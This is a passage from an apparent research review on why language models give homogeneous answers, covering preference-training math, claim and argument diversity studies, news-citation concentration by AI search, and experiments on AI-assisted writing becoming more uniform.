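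Individually, the models did as well as people or better, but their answers were much more alike than people's, even when Wenger and Kenett used only one model from each of seven developers. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but people's answers still varied more. These tests have little to do with news or advice, but they show that the similarity extends beyond models from the same family.

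Choosing what matters in a document is closer to what an assistant does when it answers from web pages. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes. They asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank each document's sentences by importance, then compared the top fifth of each model's ranking with a same-sized set of sentences from each reader.

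In a typical document, each set had 14 sentences. Two readers had 4.1 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Some overlap is bound to occur because both people and models choose certain positions and lengths more often, such as sentences near the beginning. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore subtracted the overlap they would expect from position and length alone:

excess agreement = (sentences in common − expected sentences in common) / sentences chosen

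The expected overlap was about 3.5 sentences for the readers and 5.9 for the two models. The actual overlap exceeded this by 0.6 and 2.8 sentences, respectively, which is an excess agreement of 0.04 and 0.20. These two models are unusually similar. The median excess agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, 2.3 times the figure for readers.

The study's design may explain part of the gap. All the models had the same instruction, while one reader may have been looking for a quotation and another for a statistic. The researchers also used the models' top choices but picked at random from the sentences a reader had marked. When they picked at random from the models' choices too, the gap between the two leading models and the readers halved.

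Newer models agreed with each other more, with excess agreement of 0.056 for pairs from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. Pairs of small models agreed no more than pairs of readers did, at 0.041. Nakayashiki and Watanabe can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but it stopped at about the level of agreement between readers.

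### Generative monoculture

A model's answers can also be narrower than the human writing it learned from. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, call this generative monoculture. For a given task, they compare the spread of some attribute in the source text with its spread in the model's output:

spread of h(x) in model output < spread of h(x) in source text

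Here x is a piece of text and h(x) is the attribute, such as the sentiment of a book review or the algorithm in a computer program. The spread can be entropy or another measure of variety.

Wu and colleagues took ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books and had several models generate up to ten reviews for each book. A classifier then marked each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books with an average score above 0.95, where 1 means entirely positive. With ten reviews, one negative review brings the average below 0.95.

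| Source of the reviews | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, a base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 after training on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, which also had training on human preferences | 82.1% |

With a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both reached 100%. Someone who asked another of these assistants for a second opinion on a controversial book would probably have received more praise.

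Narrowing can also remove bad answers. On programming problems, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than people, but their solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution. A programmer loses little when a model leaves out programs that don't work. The harm is clearer when training on people's preferences makes every review positive, because readers also need to know what critics disliked.

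The base model's reviews were nearly as mixed as those on Goodreads, so Wu and colleagues suspect that post-training makes reviews more uniform. But their comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage, because Vicuna and Llama-2-chat came from different developers who used different data.

### Shared training text

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn their common answers before post-training, from the text used to train the base model. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and let it continue. The metaphors were fairly varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, which makes the text look like an assistant's reply, the metaphors became much more uniform, though the model had no post-training. The table shows the most common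 comparison in 100 attempts.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Three base models from different developers compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge more often than to anything else. They did not all agree on the most common comparison for time or nostalgia. The base model's reviews in the book-review study looked so varied partly because it could write like many kinds of reviewer, not just like an assistant.

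Fortier and colleagues then tested how easily new examples can change these patterns. They trained the Llama base model on about 1,000 questions and answers, including 30 metaphors on other topics. The resulting model already had a strong tendency toward one comparison for four of the five topics. When they added a single example of the most common comparison for each topic, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of the answers. A single example of an unlikely comparison, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect. The model began to produce an unlikely time metaphor only after they added five to seven copies of it.

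These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens existing tendencies more easily than it creates new ones. But commercial developers use far more examples, and Fortier and colleagues did not trace the metaphors to the original training text. In a preliminary check, a metaphor's frequency in that text did not by itself predict whether it would dominate. The training text of recent base models may also include many chatbot answers from the web, so these models' tendencies could partly come from older assistants.

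Shared training text is a plausible reason for similar answers even from models built in different countries, because their developers can all collect the same web pages. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found slightly more agreement between models from different countries (0.095) than between models from the same country (0.090). This makes it less likely that national collections of text explain most of the similarity, but it is weak evidence about the effect of text that developers everywhere use.

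### Learning from other models

Developers often train one model on another's answers. If two companies use the same "teacher" model, both of their models can pick up its habits. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the overlap they found, though they did not test it.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied the effect of such examples on one family of models, Olmo 3. Its developers published intermediate versions, so the researchers could measure how varied the answers were after each stage of training. They gave each version prompts from 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

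The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The "Instruct" version started from the model produced by Think's first stage and was then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. "RL-Zero" went straight to reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

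| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity while learning from the two teachers. The loss was even larger, 78%, on a set of questions about people's values. Instruct regained some diversity when it learned from more sources, then lost much of it in preference training. The training examples for Think and Instruct also differed in other ways, so the number of teachers may not fully explain the difference. RL-Zero kept its variety, but its stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons, while the other two versions' stories won more than 97%.

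Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety within each model, so their results don't directly show that student models with the same teacher resemble each other. But the metaphor experiments suggest how this could happen. One unusual example had no effect but several copies of it did, and a repetitive teacher model supplies the same idea many times.

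### Why preference training favors typical answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people who rate answers mildly prefer familiar text, and that preference training turns this into a strong tendency for models to give the most typical answer.

Preference training starts from a reference model. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives the answer y to some question, and let the reward r(y) be a score for how much people like that answer. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that make the following quantity as large as possible:

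average of r(y) − β × average of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Both averages are over answers drawn from the new model. The first makes popular answers more likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. It penalizes the new model for differing from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

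To find the best probabilities, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we put that into the original quantity, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

β log Z − β × average of log [π(y) / π\*(y)]

Z does not depend on π. The remaining average is another divergence, so it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

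Now suppose that raters reward familiarity as well as quality. Zhang and colleagues use the log probability of an answer under the reference model as a measure of its familiarity, and write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. They also include a term that is the same for every answer to a question, which cancels out. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) is π_ref(y) to the power α/β, the result is

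π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Their probabilities under the new model are then the old ones raised to a power greater than 1 and rescaled to keep the same total.

Suppose a resident asks for the most important thing to know about the tram, and three equally good answers lead with cost, travel times or air quality. Their original probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, each probability is cubed and then divided by the sum of the cubes, which gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

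| Answer leads with | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Travel times | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Air quality | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.93, and the effective number of answers from 2.8 to 1.9. Raters only liked familiar text a little more, and none thought "cost" was a better answer, but that slight preference made the most common answer even more common. If α were zero, the power would be 1 and the probabilities would not change.

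### How strong is the taste for familiarity?

Zhang and colleagues tested for this taste using HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an analysis of 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how probable each answer was under two large base models and found that raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using the other. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in probability raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

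Even when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may be clearer or better organized, which would give raters good reason to call it more helpful. The researchers also tested five smaller base models on four sets of preference data. These models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer between 52% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but this test did not control for correctness.

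We also can't tell from these estimates how much narrowing to expect. The researchers fitted α to the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give a power of 6.7. But for an answer of 200 tokens, the average is the total divided by 200, so the equivalent α is about 0.003 and the power is 1.03. The evidence supports a taste for familiar text, but that taste could have little effect on long answers.

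The timing of the losses also suggests that this taste is only part of the explanation. Fortier and colleagues found that answers from four Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models were already very similar after training on example answers, before preference training. Later stages raised the similarity only modestly, and mostly for the same questions. In Olmo 3's Think version, preference training accounted for just 4 points of the loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some models give answers that are more varied than the examples they should match, so narrowing isn't guaranteed.

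Preference training can narrow answers even when raters don't prefer familiar ones. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and found that reward models matched those ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Small errors in a reward model's scores can have large effects. If two answers start out equally likely and the reward model wrongly scores one of them 0.2 higher, training with β at 0.1 makes that answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%.

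If developers train their reward models on similar data, these errors could push their models toward the same answers. This is plausible because some widely used preference data contains ratings by GPT-4 rather than people, and Olmo 3's Instruct version also learned from pairs of answers that a GPT model had judged. But none of these studies measured how much more alike companies' models become when their preference data is similar.

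### Repetitive models do not always agree

A model can repeat itself without giving the same answers as other models. For example, if one model always picked heads and another always picked tails, they would never agree. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case of repetition. When a prompt asked for a random choice among equally likely options, models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, they favored one option over another by odds of more than a million to one. The paper attributes this to post-training for following instructions.

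Sharpening by preference training can also make two models agree more or less often, depending on whether they already favor the same answer. Suppose two companies' reference models both lead with cost 50% of the time, travel times 30% and air quality 20%. The chance that both lead with the same topic when answering a resident is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. If preference training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the chance rises to 64%. But if the second company's reference model instead leads with travel times 50% of the time and cost 30%, the same training lowers the chance of a match from 34% to 27%, even though it makes each model more repetitive.

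A preference for typical answers makes models more alike only if the same answers are typical for each of them. Shared training text can ensure this, as it may have done for doubt and shadows. For time, two of the three base models most often wrote about a thief. Sharpening alone would have made them write about thieves even more often, yet finished models most often write about a river. This may be because the prompts were worded differently, since Fortier and colleagues found that changing the example metaphors could change a base model's most common comparison. If the prompts don't explain the difference, something later in training must have moved the models toward the river, and answers copied from other models are an obvious candidate.

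## The range of claims and sources in assistants' answers

It matters little if every assistant compares time to a river, but it matters more if every assistant gives the same few facts about nuclear weapons or the same argument about a tram line. Studies of metaphors can't show whether assistants repeat the same facts and arguments, so other researchers have counted the claims, arguments, topics and sources in models' answers. Some have also compared the answers with web search, which assistants partly replace.

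### Counting claims

The largest count comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?* Its current version, from 2026, covers 27 models and 155 topics, most of them people and events from 12 countries. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers sent each model 200 differently worded requests about every topic, such as a request for an essay on democracy. This produced 1.7 million answers.
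2. They used a language model to split the answers into single claims, about 70 million in all.
3. They put two claims in the same group if each one implied the other.
4. They computed the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

The third step avoids a weakness of embedding similarity, which can be high even when two sentences contradict each other. A sentence that calls the mathematician Claude Shannon the father of information theory and another that denies it have a similarity of 0.94. Neither implies the other, so the researchers' method counts them as two claims.

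Before the last step, the researchers had to make the samples comparable. A repetitive model may run out of new claims quickly, while a varied one still has many left when the sampling stops. An equal number of claims from each would therefore understate the difference. Wright and colleagues instead estimated each sample's coverage, the probability that the next claim would belong to a group already seen:

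coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 claims about the tram include 20 groups of one and 10 groups of two, the coverage is about 80%. The researchers then shrank the samples to match the lowest coverage among the models.

Diversity rose over about three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times GPT-4o's. When Wright and colleagues scored the same answers with the embedding method from *Artificial Hivemind*, most of the increase disappeared. Two models can therefore look equally repetitive by that method even when one makes many more distinct claims.

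Even so, every model's answers were less diverse than the results of a simple Google search. The researchers searched for each topic's name and took the text of up to 40 results. The effective number of claims was 3,110 for search and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search was thus 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7% less diverse than search. The press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mixes up the two percentages. The real gap is probably larger, because the search samples often had lower coverage than the models' samples.

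The study included no Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek models, and no model released after August 2025. Given how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, a newer model could have matched this baseline since then.

### Retrieval, size and language

Retrieval made the answers more varied. The average effective number was about 940 when models answered from their parameters alone and about 1,600 when they also received passages from the top 20 search results. Different requests fetched different passages, so the models had new material each time. But the researchers also shuffled the relevant passages to vary what the models received, which a commercial assistant might not do.

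Larger models produced a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones had an effective number of claims about 220 higher and large ones about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same claims. Alternatively, small models may make more mistakes, which would raise their number because the method doesn't check whether claims are true. Five different wrong opening dates for a tram line would count as five claims. Size alone doesn't determine the range, since GPT-5 is presumably a large model.

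The researchers compared answers that the models wrote without retrieval to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages, to find out whose knowledge the models reproduced. For five of eight countries, the answers covered a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local ones. The reverse was not true for any country. All the questions were in English, so someone who asks about Korean history in Korean may get a different selection of claims.

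Retrieval helped most for countries whose search results were already varied (a correlation of 0.73), and the researchers ran their searches from the United States. An assistant that searches the web in English from an American address may therefore find plenty of new material about Roe v. Wade and much less about the Tigray War.

### Forty pages are more than anyone reads

Few people read 40 web pages on a topic. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension hid AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places among its search results. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results per search when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible. Even at the higher rate, a person would need about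 66 searches to open 40 pages.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found a similar difference. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the summary. When the Pew Research Center published these findings in 2025, Google said the set of searches was unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Agarwal and Sen's random assignment rules out the possibility that summaries merely appear on searches where people click less anyway. Their participants clicked far more often overall, perhaps because the researchers recruited active desktop users.

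The 18.7% gap therefore describes what is available to a population, not what one person reads. The assistant side of the comparison also overstates what one person would see, because nobody sends an assistant 200 requests about democracy. For one reader, an assistant could be the wider source. Suppose 40 pages about the tram contain twelve considerations in total, but each page has only three. A resident who opens one page learns three, while an assistant that combines several pages might list six. But if everyone asks the assistant and gets the same six, nobody raises the other six at the town hall, whereas residents who open different pages might together raise all twelve.

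*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower baseline. The researchers sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI search systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. They took only the titles and short extracts of the first ten results from ordinary search, which is all many people look at. A language model then listed the main concepts in the results for each query. Ordinary search covered 78% of these concepts on average, and the AI systems covered 71% to 78%. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for high coverage.

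With that baseline, the gap almost disappears. But concepts are broader than claims, and short extracts leave out most of a page. Kirsten and colleagues found more concepts when they used the full pages, though some were less relevant to the query.

Ordinary search still did better on vague or ambiguous queries, such as "what is an example of inequality?" At the tenth percentile, where the systems agreed least, ordinary search covered 67% of the concepts, compared with 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for a version of GPT-4o that chose whether to search.

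Lists of results also show disagreement that a single answer can hide. Kirsten and colleagues collected questions whose answer could be yes, no or a mixture. All ten ordinary search results gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of these questions, while the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. When the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, with the systems at their default settings, the verdict changed in 11% to 27% of cases. For example, an AI Overview's answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes. Such changes raise pooled diversity because different people get different verdicts, but each person sees only one.

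The form of an answer may affect what people learn, even when the facts are the same. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) describes seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from AI summaries reported shallower knowledge than people who used web links, and they later gave sparser and less original advice. The proposed explanation is that people learn more when they have to find and combine information themselves.

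People who click less per search may still visit as many websites over a longer period. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used American browsing records from 2019 to 2024 and found that people who adopted language models tended to explore more of the web, though this may be because curious people adopted the models first. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the summaries didn't change how many searches people ran, so the summaries did reduce total visits to other sites.

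### Arguments in public debates

People need arguments as well as facts before a vote, and the arguments made by models from different companies overlap much more than those made by people. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by language models with 1,039 short human essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in *Boston Review*. The researchers gave the same debate questions to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax. They then used a language model to extract each essay's main argument and supporting points, and to judge which ones substantially overlapped.

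Larger groups are more likely to contain repeats, so Kim and colleagues calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of fixed size. If n essays answer a question, and dᵢ of the others make the same argument as essay i, the probability that essay i is unique in a random sample of m essays that includes it is

C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if one of eight other writers shares an argument, the probability that it is unique in a sample of five is 35/70, or one half. The table gives the average over all arguments.

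| Share of unique arguments | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six recent *Boston Review* forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Supporting points for the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated arguments for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification, the advertising that created the obsession, or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. The models' supporting points also tended to be more general, such as a reference to "research" or a recommendation for a balanced framework, whereas a human writer might cite Hurricane Sandy or propose physically separated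 bicycle lanes.

The 3.4% figure probably overstates the difference. Kim and colleagues sampled each model several times but kept only one representative main argument per model, which removes any variety within a model. They kept every human argument. The editors had also invited the human writers, presumably to get a range of views, and five people chosen at random might agree more often. The comparison is still relevant because people do read newspaper debate pages, and a reader who replaced one with answers from five assistants would mostly see the same argument five times.

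The models could produce other arguments on request. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of the main arguments were unique. However, each model produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person had made. Many of the models' additional arguments appeared in none of the human essays, though that doesn't make them bad.

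Kim and colleagues also tested whether automated judges of writing favor common arguments. All six judges favored essays with shared arguments over essays with unique ones. When people had written both essays, the judges did so in 59% to 75% of debates. Two of the judges were reward models trained on human preferences. Developers who train assistants with such models may therefore be rewarding common arguments, much as human raters reward familiar text.

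### Which solutions come up

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tried to identify what is missing when models' answers about climate change narrow. They asked 29 models to describe the best or most promising solution, usually in one sentence. They worded the request in 64 ways, such as asking for "the best concrete approach", and sampled each version 50 times. They then sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics. For eight families of open models, they compared base models with post-trained versions.

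Post-training made renewable energy much more common in the answers, and it made social and political approaches and alternative economic systems rarer. The effect on renewable energy was larger in bigger models. Peter and colleagues report that the topic was about 45 times more likely to appear in the answers of large post-trained models than in those of small base models, but this figure is a ratio of odds:

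odds = p / (1 − p)

If a base model mentions renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 11, or a probability of 92%. That is a large increase, but the topic would appear between four and five times as often, not 45 times.

Post-training made the open models mention nuclear power less, but the small, cheap versions of commercial models that Peter and colleagues tested (from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) mentioned it much more often. These models also favored carbon pricing more than the others did. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, post-training promoted retraining and universal basic income and suppressed reforms of landlordship and pensions. Peter and colleagues see a bias toward technical fixes in the climate answers, but universal basic income is not really a technical fix. A preference for ideas already prominent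 in public debate would explain both results about as well.

The wording of the request probably contributed too. One sentence can fit only a few solutions, and the word "concrete" may favor answers like solar panels over a new economic system. None of the models could search the web, and the researchers left out the most capable commercial models because sampling them so often would have cost too much. The results therefore show what models tend to mention first rather than everything a user would learn from a longer conversation.

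### Which news outlets AI systems cite

When an assistant does search, the range of its answer depends partly on which pages it fetches. For news, AI systems seem to rely on fewer outlets than the public does. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared visits to news websites with how often five AI systems cited them, using a standard index of market concentration:

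HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is an outlet's share of all visits or citations. If one outlet has all of them, the index is 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives another version of the effective number, which weights the largest outlets more heavily than the entropy version does. For one outlet with 70% and three with 10% each, this version is 1.92 and the entropy version is 2.56.

| AI system | Concentration of citations ÷ concentration of visits |
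|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 |
| Copilot | 1.60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 |
| Grok | 1.23 |

The figures are medians across 76 countries. With Gemini's ratio, if a country's visits were as concentrated as if they were split equally among ten outlets, its citations would be as concentrated as if they were split equally among fewer than five. The results were similar but weaker when Carragher and Carley grouped outlets by owner.

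The AI systems' rankings of outlets also matched each other more closely than their shared link to popularity would explain. The correlation between a system's ranking and the ranking by visits was 0.51. If popularity alone connected the systems, the correlation between any two would be about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, but it was 0.65. Asking a second assistant therefore widens the range of sources, but by less than it would if the systems chose independently.

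Part of the concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer has room for only a few citations. The questions were also mostly in English and weighted toward the United States. Carragher and Carley treat the results as hypotheses for longer studies to test. They calculate that the concentration of American news would rise by 33% if all searches went through AI Overviews and readers followed the citations, compared with 10% from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. People rarely click on those citations, so the 33% figure measures which outlets supply the answers more than it predicts which ones people will visit.

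Studies of individual countries and systems find that a few outlets dominate, but they differ on which ones. In Britain, the think tank IPPR sent 100 news questions to four AI tools. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, on average, 34% of a tool's citations of journalism went to a single outlet. The BBC, the country's most popular news source, did not appear in any answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, according to IPPR's *Revealed*, but Perplexity cited it widely. People who use different tools may therefore get different but equally narrow selections of news.

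Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated the same index from IPPR's figures and found far more concentration than in 2017 British data on search, social media and direct visits. As Nielsen notes, the older data tracked real people while the newer data came from invented questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The choice of measure can change which system looks narrowest. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and 31.9% of those from Google's. The top 20 for Perplexity's models received a smaller share than Google's, but Perplexity's citations were more unequal across all outlets because its models cited many outlets only once or twice.

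That pattern also helps explain why AI search can look both broad and narrow. A system can cite thousands of obscure pages once each and still take most of its news from a few outlets. Kirsten and colleagues found that, across all kinds of websites, 53% of the sites AI Overviews used were outside the first ten ordinary results, and 27% were outside the first hundred. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also found that generative search was less likely to use popular websites, as well as educational and government ones, and that it retrieved more from Google's own sites.

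Asking in a local language can introduce a different bias from the English one that Wright and colleagues found. Carragher and Carley used a separate collection of real users' questions to study how AI systems cited a country's own news outlets. State-controlled media received 16.7% of those citations when people asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, although people who write in Russian may also ask about different things.

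## What shared models do to people's writing and ideas

Reviews, essays and research papers written with an assistant become part of their readers' information diets, as do the residents' letters to the council. People often ask for this kind of help. According to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), writing and practical guidance account for more than half of ChatGPT messages.

Similar answers from models don't necessarily lead to similar writing, because writers can reject a suggestion, rework it or ask for another, and they still have ideas of their own. Researchers have compared texts that people wrote with and without an assistant to find out what happens in practice.

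### Essays with and without suggestions

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to answer questions such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model), and one with InstructGPT (GPT-3 with post-training on human feedback). When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. The 300 essays covered ten topics, with ten essays per topic in each condition.

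The score for an essay *d* was its average similarity to the other essays on its topic:

homogenization(d) = [Σ sim(d, d′)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of essays on the topic in that condition, and the sum runs over all of them except *d*. Padmakumar and He also used a language model to reduce each essay to about seven key points, which let them compare arguments as well as wording.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
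|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 11.9% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The two models supplied similar amounts of text, about a third of each essay, so the amount of help can't explain the difference. Post-training is a more likely cause, since it also makes models' own answers less varied. The size of the effect depends on what is counted. The repetition of single words hardly changed, but the share of repeated five-word phrases rose from 0.9% to 2.3%.

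The passages that people wrote themselves were as varied as before. The essays became more alike because the model put similar text into many of them. If so, convergence should depend heavily on how much of each text comes from the model. Let *a* be the share of points that a shared model supplies, *q* the chance that two of the model's points match, and *p* the chance that any other two points match:

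chance of a match = a²q + (1 − a²)p

Suppose 40% of the points in the residents' letters come from one assistant, two points from the assistant match 40% of the time, and any other pair matches 5% of the time. The chance that two points match is then 10.6%, compared with 5% if nobody used the assistant. If the assistant supplies 80% of the points, the chance rises to 27.4%, because doubling its share makes pairs in which both points come from it four times as common. The experiment used models that continued a writer's sentences, so it may understate what happens when an assistant drafts the whole letter.

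### Better stories, less variety

The best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), found that AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Their ratings of "usefulness" covered how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a publishable book.

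| Compared with writers who worked alone | One AI idea available | Up to five AI ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the group (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The gains went mostly to less creative writers. Before the experiment, participants had to name ten words as different from each other as possible. For those who did badly on this test, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and their usefulness by 11.5%. This put them level with the writers who had done well, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

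One AI idea raised the average story's similarity score by about a tenth of the range among people who worked alone. The increases look small in points because that whole range was only 8.1 points. The stories also became more similar to the ideas GPT-4 had offered, and access to five ideas instead of one did little to prevent this.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while the group produces a narrower range of stories. Someone who reads one story, or a resident who sends one letter, benefits from the better writing. The loss falls on people who read many stories or letters, such as an editor or the council. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, by Doshi, Hauser and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the same pattern in later experiments, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

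### Whose style becomes the common one

When people from different cultures use the same model, their writing may become more alike, with some groups changing more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). Participants wrote in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. AI supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

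With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Similarity within each group also rose, but by less. To measure how far each group had moved toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions brought the Indians' essays closer to the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' essays closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

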